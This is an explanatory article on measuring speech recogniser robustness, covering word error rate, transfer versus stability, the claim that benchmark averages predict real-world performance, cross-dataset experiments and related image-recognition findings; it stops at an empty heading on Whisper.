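# Measuring speech recognition robustness: performance across datasets and finer diagnosis of failures

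## Two meanings of robustness, and how word error rate is computed

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a computer. Systems that do this, called speech recognisers, are used to dictate messages, give commands to phones and household devices, caption videos, and transcribe meetings and customer calls. Most current recognisers are neural networks trained on hundreds or thousands of hours of transcribed recordings. Developers evaluate a recogniser by running it on a test set, a collection of recordings kept out of training, and comparing its output with a human-made reference transcript. The usual score is the word error rate (WER), roughly the percentage of words that the recogniser gets wrong.

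A speech recogniser can score very well on one test set and badly on another. Researchers call a recogniser robust if it performs well across conditions, but they disagree about how to measure this. Many report error rates on several datasets and average them. Critics respond that the datasets may not resemble everyday speech, and that a few averages don't show what goes wrong. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers use "robust" in two senses.

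### Why a phone call is harder than an audiobook

Speech read aloud is easier to recognize than conversation. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough error rates from around 2023 and 2024 for several kinds of English. The best systems got about 1.4% of words wrong on the cleaner half of LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. The figure was 5.8% for Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers, 11% for calls between family members, and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. People seem to speak more slowly and clearly when they read aloud or address a machine than when they talk to each other. Noise, the microphone and the speaker's accent also make recognition harder.

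The telephone also removes part of the sound. A standard phone recording has 8,000 samples per second and cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz, while LibriSpeech recordings have 16,000 and reach 8,000 Hz. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) converted all their audio to the higher rate so that one model could process it, but conversion does not restore the missing upper half of the spectrum, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies. Test segments are also shorter in the telephone data, averaging 8 words compared with 19 in LibriSpeech. One of the paper's models, trained only on audiobooks, had a WER of 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 27.6% on Switchboard.

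Droppo and Acero's handbook chapter *Environmental Robustness* gives the general reason, which is that a recogniser matches patterns and tends to make errors on patterns unlike anything in its training material. They call this difference acoustic mismatch. The jump from 2.7% to 27.6% shows that a mismatch exists, but not how much of the increase came from the narrow frequency band and how much from hesitations, short turns or the callers' choice of words.

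### Counting errors

Scoring software lines up the recogniser's output with the reference transcript and finds the smallest number of single-word edits that turns one into the other. An edit can be a substitution (a wrong word in place of the right one), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference:

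WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a person says "turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser puts out "turn of the kitchen light now".

| Reference | turn | off | the | kitchen | lights | (none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | turn | of | the | kitchen | light | now |
| Error | | substitution | | | substitution | insertion |

Two substitutions and one insertion over five reference words give a WER of 60%. Because the denominator counts only reference words, insertions can raise the WER above 100%. If a person says "stop" and the system outputs "stop at the top", three insertions over one reference word give a WER of 300%.

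Different lists of errors can give the same total. In the kitchen example, the software could equally well pair "lights" with "now" and treat "light" as the extra word, and the count would still be three. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives a worse case, in which the reference is "some things are worth noting" and the output is "something worth nothing period". Eleven alignments tie at five errors, and in at least one of them "worth" counts as a mistake although the recogniser got it right. These ties don't change the WER, but they matter to anyone who wants to know which words a recogniser gets wrong.

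Before counting errors, scorers normalise both texts by expanding contractions, writing out numbers, unifying British and American spelling, and removing or standardising fillers such as "um". Without this step, a literal comparison of the reference "it's seven thirty" with the output "it is 7:30" would find three errors in three words, even though the transcription is good. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021), in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?*, point out that the people who make the transcripts must also decide whether to write "wanna" or "want to" and whether to keep an "uh" at all. So when a recogniser's WER is higher on a new dataset, some of the increase may come from different transcription habits.

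WER also gives every word the same weight. Aksënova and colleagues imagine a voicemail system with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong. Almost anyone would prefer one with a WER of 3.5% that makes virtually no mistakes on phone numbers. In the kitchen example, "of" for "off" and the extra "now" each count as one error, though only the first affects the word that determines the command.

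### Pooled error rates and averages

A test set holds many utterances, and there are two ways to get one figure from them. The pooled WER adds up the errors in all the utterances and divides by the total number of reference words. The alternative is to compute a WER for each utterance and take the plain mean. Writing E for the errors in an utterance and N for its reference words:

Pooled WER = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

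Mean of utterance WERs = (WER₁ + WER₂ + … + WERₙ) / n

If the kitchen command, with three errors in five words, is scored together with a 45-word voicemail containing two errors, pooling gives 5 errors in 50 words, or 10%. Averaging the two utterances' separate WERs, 60% and 4.4%, gives 32.2%. Both calculations are correct, but pooling weights each utterance by its length, so a long, easy voicemail can obscure the failure of a short command. The plain mean is probably closer to what voice assistant users experience, since most of their requests are short. The pooled figure is probably closer to the experience of someone correcting an hour of transcript by hand.

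Aksënova and colleagues argue that a word-weighted average is not enough by itself. Given two recognisers with the same WER, they would almost always prefer the one whose results vary less between recordings, because its worst case is easier to predict. They suggest reporting the standard deviation and high percentiles, such as the WER that 95% of utterances stay below.

Researchers also have to choose weights when they combine whole datasets. Likhomanenko and colleagues give each of their five public datasets equal weight. If a dataset has several test sets, they average those first so that it counts only once. Forty-two minutes of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal* therefore count as much as nearly 26 hours of Common Voice, which volunteers record at home on their own equipment. Equal weighting prevents the two largest collections from dominating, as they would if all the words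 were pooled, but it makes the result depend on which datasets the researchers chose to include.

### Transfer and stability

The abstract of *Recent Advances in Robust Speech Recognition Technology*, a collection of articles, defines robustness as the need to keep accuracy high "even when the quality of the input speech is degraded", or when speech differs between training and testing. These two meanings sound alike, but they lead to different measurements.

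Transfer means low error on datasets the model was not trained on. Researchers measure it by running the trained model on such datasets and reporting the WERs or their average. Datasets usually differ in many ways at once, including microphones, speakers, topics, speaking style and transcription conventions, so these WERs reflect the combined effect of the differences without isolating any one of them.

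Stability is little added error when one known factor changes. Droppo and Acero use the word in this sense: they call a system robust if its accuracy "does not degrade very much" under noise, echo or an accent. The measurement needs two sets of recordings that differ, as far as possible, in that factor alone. Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, subtract one error rate from the other and call the difference WER degradation:

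WER degradation = WER under the difficult condition − WER on clean speech

Droppo and Acero report an example from Aurora 2, a test in which people speak strings of digits and researchers add noise at set levels. They give the level as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where a lower figure means louder noise. A model trained only on clean recordings recognised 99.62% of words in clean speech and 66.01% at 10 dB, a loss of almost 34 percentage points. A second model, whose training included noisy recordings, went from 99.45% to 95.98%, a loss of about 3.5 points. The second model is far more stable under noise but slightly less accurate on clean speech.

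A recogniser can be robust in one sense but not in the other. The invented figures below illustrate this with two recognisers, neither of which was trained on any of the three datasets. The echo test uses the same clean recordings twice, once unaltered and once with strong echo added.

| | Recogniser A | Recogniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 8% | 17% |
| Phone calls | 12% | 20% |
| Lectures | 7% | 20% |
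| Average of the three datasets | 9% | 19% |
| Clean recordings | 5% | 16% |
| Same recordings with strong echo | 35% | 18% |
| WER degradation from echo (points) | 30 | 2 |

A is much better on transfer and much worse on stability under echo. Both can be true if the speakers in all three datasets sat close to their microphones, since the recordings would then contain hardly any echo and the average could not reflect A's weakness to it. A buyer who wanted to transcribe meetings in a large, bare room would choose badly if they relied only on the average.

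The degradation figure can also mislead because it leaves out the clean error rate, so it is only useful alongside that rate. If a mild echo raised A's error rate from 5% to 8% and B's from 16% to 17%, B would still be more stable, with an increase of one point rather than three. But B would still get about twice as many words wrong as A in the echo.

Both meanings concern changes that nobody designed to cause errors. They exclude deliberate attacks, in which someone computes a small alteration to the sound that makes the recogniser fail but that a human listener barely notices, if at all. Resistance to attacks is a separate property. Shah and colleagues found that the models that best withstood ordinary distortion were mediocre against attacks.

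### The claim and the objection

The dispute began with a claim by Likhomanenko and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2020, that the average WER over a large enough set of benchmarks is "a good proxy for performance on real-world noisy data". A benchmark here is one or more test sets with fixed scoring rules. For real-world data they used a private collection of social-media videos, with separate error rates for its clean, noisy and extreme portions. They did not specify how many benchmarks are enough, but they concluded that no single public test set is sufficient and advised researchers to report results on several, including at least a collection of TED talks.

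Their paper measures how well models transfer across domains, which are kinds of speech and recording situation, such as audiobooks or meetings. The experiments train models on some datasets and test them on others, so it is fair to infer that they equate robustness with this transfer. However, the paper does not formally define robustness. The closest it comes is a remark that "a robust model scoring well on all these benchmarks exists". They also use the word more narrowly, for tolerance of background noise.

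Shah and colleagues, whose benchmark first appeared in March 2024 and applies known distortions to clean recordings, object to this style of evaluation on two grounds. They say results are hard to compare when researchers each pick their own datasets, and cite the 2020 paper as one example. They also call benchmarks made up of many natural datasets "often too coarse" to show which conditions cause a model trouble. Their example is Common Voice, whose recordings mix cheap microphones, background noise and non-native pronunciation in unknown proportions, so a high WER could come from any of these. The same objection applies to the clean, noisy and extreme error rates, which rank recordings by difficulty without showing what made them difficult.

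They also concede that tests on natural recordings may accurately reflect how a model performs in the average real case. This is close to what Likhomanenko and colleagues claimed, and it narrows the disagreement. Likhomanenko and colleagues offer a forecast of total error on new speech, while their critics ask for a diagnosis. A forecast can be accurate without explaining anything. Recogniser A's average of 9%, for example, could be a good guide to its results on a new set of interviews.

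Aksënova and colleagues want both. They cite the 2020 finding that no single test set suffices and call for benchmarks that cover as many uses of speech recognition as possible, from dictation to podcasts. They also ask that the recordings for each use vary in speaking speed, noise, vocabulary and audio format, and come with information that would let researchers break down the results.

The average also fails as a forecast when the speech a recogniser is used on contains a factor that the benchmarks mostly lack, as with A and the echoing room. How often this happens depends on what the public datasets contain and how closely they resemble that speech.

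## Training on one dataset and testing on the others

The claim that average performance on public benchmarks can stand in for performance on real speech comes from a single experiment. Likhomanenko and colleagues, all then at Facebook, trained the same neural network separately on each of several datasets and ran each model on the test sets of all of them. They also checked whether scores on the public sets predicted scores on Facebook's own collection of social media videos. The paper has several versions, and the error rates below come from an earlier one. The latest, from May 2021, adds a few models and lists a different test set as the best predictor.

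### One network, five datasets

The network has 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and turns sound into letters. The five training sets were 82 hours of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, 452 hours of TED talks from TED-LIUM, 693 hours of Common Voice, 960 hours of LibriSpeech audiobooks, and 2,300 hours of telephone conversation from Switchboard and a similar collection, Fisher. A sixth model, the joint model, was trained on all five sets, roughly 4,500 hours in total. The later version also trains a joint model with artificial noise and echo, and adds a test on CHiME-6, a set of recordings of dinner parties.

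Because the models use the same network, differences between them should come mostly from their training data. Recognisers often also use a language model, which steers the output towards likely word sequences. The table gives word error rates without one.

| Training data | *Wall Street Journal* | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech (clean) | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 32.7 | 69.6 |
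| TED-LIUM | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 23.6 |
| Common Voice | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 46.9 |
| LibriSpeech | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 27.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 6.9 |
| All five (joint model) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |

The LibriSpeech model's error rate rises from 2.7% on LibriSpeech to 27.6% on Switchboard and 29.9% on Common Voice. The telephone model's error rate rises from 6.9% on Switchboard to 50.7% on Common Voice. No one could have predicted the size of these increases from the models' scores on their home datasets.

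The *Wall Street Journal* column is an exception. The model trained on the newspaper readings does worse on it than every other model, probably because 82 hours is too little to train a network of this size. A low error rate on that test set is also a poor predictor of how a model will do elsewhere, since the Common Voice model gets 9.7% there and 47.0% on TED talks.

Transfer also depends on the direction. The telephone model has an error rate of 14.4% on audiobooks, while the audiobook model has 27.6% on Switchboard. Part of the gap arises because audiobooks are easier for any recogniser. But compared with the model trained for each test set, the telephone model's error rate is still about 12 points higher on audiobooks, and the audiobook model's is about 21 points higher on Switchboard. So a single "distance" between two datasets can't describe transfer in both directions.

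The design cannot separate the effect of the kind of speech in a training set from the effect of its amount, as Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge. The newspaper model might fail on Switchboard because its training set contained no conversations, or because the set was so small. Amount is clearly not the only factor, though, since the TED model had less than half as much training material as the audiobook model and still made fewer errors on Switchboard.

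### The joint model and the videos

The joint model beats each of the five specialists on the specialist's own test set, although having to cover both telephone calls and audiobooks could have made it worse at each. This result is the basis for the paper's remark that a robust model for all these benchmarks exists.

The joint model's public scores do not measure transfer, however, because it trained on material from all five collections. None of the six models trained on the videos, so results on those do measure transfer. The videos also vary widely in speakers, accents, topics and recording conditions. The next table compares each model's average over the public test sets with its average on the videos, which is the unweighted mean of the paper's clean, noisy and extreme portions.

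| Training data | Public average | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| All five (joint model) | 6.6 | 26.6 |
| LibriSpeech | 17.4 | 44.6 |
| TED-LIUM | 20.0 | 35.6 |
| Switchboard and Fisher | 20.6 | 38.0 |
| Common Voice | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 50.4 | 75.6 |

The joint model, trained on a mixture of public datasets, did far better on the videos than any model trained on just one of them. It came within three points of the 23.8% that Likhomanenko and colleagues got by training the same network on 5,000 hours of the company's videos. Further training on one hour of video brought the joint model to 25.4%, and 100 hours brought it to 22.7%, slightly better than the model trained on 5,000 hours.

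The videos were difficult partly because of their wording. When the researchers added a language model built from video transcripts, the audiobook model's error rate fell from 44.6% to 34.4%, although the network that processed the sound had not changed. A high error rate on a new dataset can therefore reflect unfamiliar vocabulary and phrasing as much as noise or bad microphones.

### The regression behind the proxy claim

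To find out which public test sets best predict performance on the videos, Likhomanenko and colleagues fitted straight lines to their results. Each data point is one model decoded in one way, for instance the TED model with a language model. For each point, x is the WER on one public test set and y is the average WER on the videos:

y = a + b·x

The fit chooses a and b to make the prediction errors as small as possible. Its quality is given by r², the share of the variation in y that the line accounts for:

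r² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean)

An r² of 1 means the public score predicts the video score perfectly, and 0 means it doesn't help predict it.

In the most recent version, TED-LIUM is the best single predictor, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice is the worst, with 0.2. In the earlier version, Switchboard is the best, with 0.8, and the *Wall Street Journal* is the worst, with 0.5.

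The researchers also tried to predict the video score from all the test sets together. They had seven predictors, counting the two halves of LibriSpeech and the two telephone tests separately, but only six models. With more predictors than data points, an ordinary regression can always find weights that fit perfectly, even if the predictors are random numbers. The perfect fit in the earlier version gave negative weights to the *Wall Street Journal* and to both halves of LibriSpeech, which implies that a model could improve on videos by getting worse at audiobooks. Likhomanenko and colleagues recognised that this solution was overfitted.

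They then used the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for large weights. It minimises

(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ·(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₇|)

where λ sets how heavy the penalty is. A heavy penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, leaving only the predictors that help most. In the earlier version three test sets survived (TED-LIUM, Common Voice and Switchboard) with an r² of 0.98, and the paper advised researchers to report at least those three. *ASR in German* (2022) repeats that advice. In the later version the lasso keeps mainly TED-LIUM.

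Common Voice was one of three recommended test sets in the earlier version of the paper, but the weakest single predictor in the later one. Both findings can be true, because a test set that predicts poorly by itself can still improve predictions when combined with others. The added models may also explain the change. But a result that changes this much between versions is a weak basis for recommending datasets to other researchers.

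### How much the regression can support

Likhomanenko and colleagues report each of these single-predictor fits as significant at p < 0.001, meaning that so strong a relation would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times if the two scores were unrelated. For an r² of 0.2 that is hard to reconcile with the size of the tables. The test statistic for a regression with one predictor and n data points is

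t = √( r²·(n − 2) / (1 − r²) )

The later version's table of public scores has about 24 rows, and about 16 of them have a matching video result. An r² of 0.2 gives p ≈ 0.03 with 24 rows (t ≈ 2.3) and p ≈ 0.08 with 16 (t ≈ 1.9). Getting p below 0.001 would take about 51 rows. Rounding does not explain the difference, since even an r² of 0.25 gives p ≈ 0.01 with 24 rows. The earlier version has a similar problem, because its r² of 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.007 with the only 13 rows that have a video result. Perhaps the researchers used results they did not print, or perhaps one of the figures is wrong. TED-LIUM's r² of 0.9 would give a p well below 0.001 even with 16 rows.

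All these p-values are too low because they assume the rows are independent. Many rows are the same trained network with a different language model attached, so the number of independent cases is closer to the number of networks, which is six in the earlier version.

The regressions also use individual test sets, whereas the headline claim is about the average. The table of video results allows a rough check of that claim. A line through its six pairs has an r² of about 0.91, but the good fit depends on two models that were easy to rank. The *Wall Street Journal* model is very bad on everything and the joint model is the best on everything, so almost any measure would put them at opposite ends. Without the *Wall Street Journal* model, r² drops to 0.69, and without the joint model as well, it drops to 0.24. The four remaining points are far too few to estimate a correlation, so the 0.24 doesn't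 show that the average is a poor guide.

The five single-dataset models are harder to tell apart, and comparing their public averages would have been a poor way for a developer to choose one for video captions. The LibriSpeech model has the best average of the five, but on the videos it comes third, nine points behind the TED model. It comes third on the videos in the later version too.

"Proxy" also needs care, because the average doesn't predict the level of error directly. The line through the six pairs is roughly

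video WER ≈ 18 + 1.07 × (public average)

so a model with a public average of 5% would still get about 23% of words wrong on the videos. A developer would need results from several other models on the same videos to know about the extra 18 points.

The paper's statistics are in some tension with its conclusion that no single test set is sufficient. If TED-LIUM alone accounts for 90% of the variation in video scores, the video experiment gives little reason to run the other tests. The transfer matrix is the best defence of the conclusion. The audiobook model and the telephone model score almost the same on TED talks, 13.0% and 12.4%, but 27.6% and 6.9% on Switchboard. Scores on TED talks may therefore predict performance on social media video very well and still be useless for choosing a recogniser for phone calls. The average may also be a poor guide to other kinds of speech, since the researchers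 checked it against only one kind of target, from one company. In their conference abstract, Likhomanenko and colleagues nonetheless call the average a good proxy for "real-world data". They narrowed this to "real-world noisy data" in the later version, but that is still much broader than one collection of videos.

Likhomanenko and colleagues write that a larger study, with more kinds of acoustic and language models, "should provide a more robust conclusion". None of the later studies described below repeats the regression on a larger scale, but several repeat the training and testing with other models, languages or targets.

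### Training on mixtures

The finding that mixed training helps has held up well. In *SpeechStew*, Chan, Park and colleagues (2021) combined seven public English collections without reweighting and got results at or near the best of the time, including word error rates of 4.7% on Switchboard and 1.3% on the *Wall Street Journal*. Most of these results are on collections in the mixture, so they confirm that one model can serve many domains but are weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. On CHiME-6, which was not in the mixture, the model reached 38.9% after further training on that dataset, compared with 38.6% for an older type of system with a strong language model.

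A mixture of datasets usually contains more hours than any of its parts, so any benefit from training on it could come from variety or from quantity. In *Loquacious Set*, Parcollet, Tseng and colleagues (2025) report that a network of 100 million parameters had an error rate of 19.5% on Common Voice when trained on Common Voice alone, and 15.9% when trained on a 25,000-hour mixture. Two of their training sets contain the same amounts of Common Voice, European Parliament speeches and audiobooks, but one also includes 12,000 hours of speech from the internet, with less reliable transcripts. For a network of 250 million parameters, this addition lowered the error rate on Common Voice from 16.6% to 14.6% and on the parliamentary speeches from 8.2% to 7.6%. Speech from other domains evidently helped, although adding it increased both quantity and variety.

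Parcollet and colleagues nevertheless consider training data that matches the test data to be the main factor. Their 100-million-parameter model's error rate on parliamentary speech fell from 16.0% to 8.8% when the training set grew from 250 to 2,500 hours, but only to 7.9% when it grew to 25,000. They suggest that the second improvement was smaller because the 2,500-hour set already held 500 of the 550 available hours of parliamentary recordings.

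Mixing datasets in training can also worsen results on one of them. *BuzzASR* (2026), which presents more than 100 single-language recognisers, compares models trained only on FLEURS, a multilingual collection of read sentences, with models trained on both FLEURS and Common Voice. The mixed models were better by a factor of 1.15 on Common Voice and only 1.03 on the two test sets combined, but they were worse by a factor of 1.33 on FLEURS. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the joint model was best on every test set. FLEURS and Common Voice both consist of people reading sentences aloud, so they differ much less than audiobooks and telephone calls do.

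There is another reason to be cautious about a low average from a model trained on the benchmarks' own collections. *DeCRED* (2025), which uses a similar mixture of about 6,000 hours, warns that a model can overfit to each dataset's annotation style. For example, a model can lower its average by learning that one collection's transcripts include every "uh" and another's leave them out, without recognising speech any better. The researchers therefore standardised the transcripts and also tested on four datasets from outside the mixture, which makes it harder to get a good score by learning the habits of particular transcribers.

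### Other languages and newer networks

German models also do worse on unfamiliar datasets. *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models* (2021) tested German models built with Mozilla's open-source DeepSpeech. Word error rates always rose dramatically when a model was tested on a corpus other than the one it was trained on, usually so much that the model was no longer useful. The model trained on German Common Voice transferred somewhat better than those trained on two other corpora, which the researchers attributed to its many different voices. In the English experiment, however, Common Voice was one of the worst datasets to train on for transfer. A dataset's value for training seems to depend on its language, its size and what the other datasets contain, so the English ranking should not be applied to other languages.

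Starting from a large, already trained recogniser does not prevent the problem either. *Swivuriso* (2025) used Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI trained on a very large collection of speech in many languages. It trained one copy further on the new Swivuriso corpus and another on the older NCHLT corpus, using seven South African languages. Each copy did best on the corpus it was further trained on, but the losses on the other corpus were very unequal. The NCHLT copy's error rate was 57 percentage points higher on Swivuriso than on NCHLT. As with audiobooks and telephone calls, testing in only one direction would have been misleading about how well models transfer between the two datasets.

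*Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) finds large differences between networks trained on the same data. Three models trained on Pashto FLEURS had error rates of 35.1%, 51.9% and 61% on FLEURS, and 35.1%, 70.7% and 71% on Common Voice. The paper attributes the first model's stability to data augmentation, or training on artificially altered copies of the recordings. It also concludes that a model's score on the dataset it was trained on does not predict its ranking on others. That conclusion is too strong for these three models, which rank in the same order on both datasets, though the gap between the second and third shrank from about nine points to 0.3. Researchers have only recently begun this kind of testing for Akan, a language of Ghana, according to *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets* (2025).

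The 2020 study used a single architecture, but a newer comparison suggests that the choice of architecture matters a great deal. *Performance Evaluation of SLAM-ASR* (Kumar, Thorbecke and colleagues, 2024) compares two recognisers built on the same pretrained speech encoder, a network that turns sound into numerical features. The conventional one adds a single layer that converts the features into text. The other, SLAM-ASR, passes them through a small trainable connector to a large language model, which writes the transcript. The researchers trained a separate version of each design on each of several datasets.

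| Design and training data | LibriSpeech | Common Voice | Contact centre | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 38.5 |
| SLAM-ASR, LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 51.5 | 69.7 | over 100 |
| Conventional, contact centre | 17.1 | 44.1 | 17.0 | 37.2 |
| SLAM-ASR, contact centre | 60.4 | 67.7 | 13.8 | over 100 |

After training on LibriSpeech, the two designs perform equally well on clean audiobooks, but SLAM-ASR makes about twice as many errors as the other design on Common Voice and on a private set of contact-centre conversations. On CallHome, a set of informal telephone conversations, its error rate exceeds 100%. Kumar and colleagues traced the extreme error rates mainly to insertions, because the language model produced long stretches of text that nobody had spoken. After training on contact-centre calls, SLAM-ASR does better than the other design on that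 dataset but much worse on the others.

These results are stronger evidence against relying on one dataset than the 2020 matrix. The models in that matrix had different training data, which a buyer might have asked about, whereas here the training data and the headline score are identical. The results also support testing on several datasets, because an average over these four would have exposed SLAM-ASR's weakness. But they don't support using a fixed formula to convert public scores into scores on other speech, since Likhomanenko and colleagues estimated theirs from a network that did not fail in this way.

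### Call centres as the target

The proxy claim would be stronger if it also held for a target other than Facebook's videos. Alpha Cephei, the company behind the Vosk speech recogniser, ran a small test of this kind when Facebook released a model from the 2020 project. Its post, *Wav2Letter RASR Model Test Results* (2021), compares that model with two of the company's own, Aspire and Daanzu. According to the post, Facebook's model was trained on about 9,000 hours of data from the private videos and public datasets.

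| Test set | Aspire | Daanzu | Facebook's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech (clean) | 11.7 | 7.1 | 3.3 |
| TED-LIUM | 11.2 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Podcasts | 19.9 | 21.2 | 15.1 |
| Call centre 1 | 54.0 | 53.0 | 42.8 |
| Call centre 2 | 33.8 | 43.0 | 30.4 |
| Call centre 3 | 35.9 | 52.8 | 33.0 |

Facebook's model is the best of the three on every set in the table, but the public scores greatly exaggerate its lead in call centres. It makes less than a third as many errors as Aspire on LibriSpeech and about half as many on TED-LIUM, but only about a tenth fewer on the second and third call-centre sets. Daanzu also beats Aspire comfortably on LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, but it does worse than Aspire on two of the three call-centre sets, by 17 points on one of them.

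The post doesn't describe the call-centre recordings or how the company scored them, so the exact figures deserve little weight. LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM also consist of read or rehearsed speech. An average that included Switchboard might have put Aspire ahead of Daanzu, but Alpha Cephei did not run that test.

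## Running one model over many test sets

Alpha Cephei ran already trained recognisers on the same test sets, which is much less work than training a separate model on every dataset. Researchers call a test zero-shot when the model was not trained on that dataset's own training recordings. Zero-shot error rates measure transfer, but since 2022 some writers have treated them as evidence of robustness in general. Their reasoning comes partly from image recognition.

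### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 conditions. Some conditions, which they call natural shifts, used new, unaltered pictures. Others, which they call synthetic shifts, added noise, blur or simulated fog to existing pictures.

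A model that does well on the standard ImageNet test usually does well on new pictures too, so its accuracy on the new pictures mostly reflects its accuracy on the standard test. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, although it lost 14 points and the first lost only five.

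To separate robustness from general accuracy, the researchers took 78 ordinary models, trained without any special measures for robustness, and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. They fitted it on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), because accuracies near 100% have little room to rise. If β(x) is the line's prediction for a model with standard accuracy x, then

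effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on the standard test)

Suppose the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of being right. On the logit scale, this is a line with slope 1 and intercept −0.69. The first model's standard accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, so the line predicts 66.7% accuracy under the shift. Its effective robustness is therefore 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. The second model's standard accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, so the line predicts 81.8%. Its effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points.

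A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice. In a test on neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among models with one common architecture, those trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate in that test than the same network without the training. Taori and colleagues therefore also report how much a training method changes accuracy on the shifted data.

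Training on much larger and more varied data was the main way to rise above the line on several natural shifts, but the gains were small and inconsistent. One model trained on a broader version of ImageNet scored 2.1 points above the line on a new set of photographs, while another trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below it.

Robustness to synthetic corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Across the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness under corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the new photographs, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For deliberate attacks the correlation was −0.05. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average of all corruptions did, but none was a consistently good predictor. The study tested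 only image models, so it can't show whether the same holds for speech. If it does, a recogniser's results under artificial noise and echo would be a weak guide to its results on a new collection of recordings.

### Accuracy on the line

Running many test sets would be of little use if standard accuracy predicted shifted accuracy everywhere. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the limits of this pattern with more than 3,000 trained models. When shifted accuracy was plotted against standard accuracy on a suitable scale, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. The fit had an R² of 0.996 for a repeat of the ImageNet test set and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, training length or amount of training data from the same source moved a model along the line but seldom off it.

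The researchers offer a simplified mathematical case in which such a line must appear. A classifier has to tell apart two clouds of points with centres at +μ and −μ and random scatter σ in every direction. For a linear classifier with weights θ,

accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and the scatter by γ, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to θ, so that movement hardly affects the result. This leaves

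Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(standard accuracy)

The slope α/γ does not depend on θ, so every classifier falls on the same line.

The argument fails if the shift changes the shape of the scatter. Random noise added equally in all directions does this, because real images don't vary equally in all directions. When Miller and colleagues added such noise to small photographs, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs. Noise tests can therefore show differences between models that standard scores don't.

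Tissue images from different hospitals were a more worrying exception. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data had accuracies ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

Speech also has exceptions. Kumar and colleagues' two recognisers did equally well on clean audiobooks but very differently elsewhere. The image results also give only limited support to Likhomanenko and colleagues' claim about averages, because most of Miller and colleagues' lines connect models trained on the same data, whereas the models in the 2020 speech experiment were trained on different data.

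A close fit may also mean that the test is weak. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) concerns spurious correlations, which are shortcuts that work in the training data and fail elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to recognise cows by the grass around them. If the new test pictures also show cows on grass, models that rely more on the shortcut will do better on both tests. The two accuracies will then rise together, even though the new test doesn't measure whether the models can recognise a cow on sand.

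Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes such shortcuts, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still display it, so they consider these benchmarks misspecified for measuring robustness to shortcuts. The benchmarks could still measure performance well on data like their own. The later abstract of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break the usual associations.

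Averaging can hide failures even when the test set contains them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will always find a few exceptions by chance, but groups this large are harder to dismiss, especially when their members share a recognisable theme. In speech, a recogniser that relies heavily on common word sequences might make fewer errors on most datasets but more on surnames and unusual requests, and an average would show only the improvement.

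### Whisper and the LibriSpeech comparison

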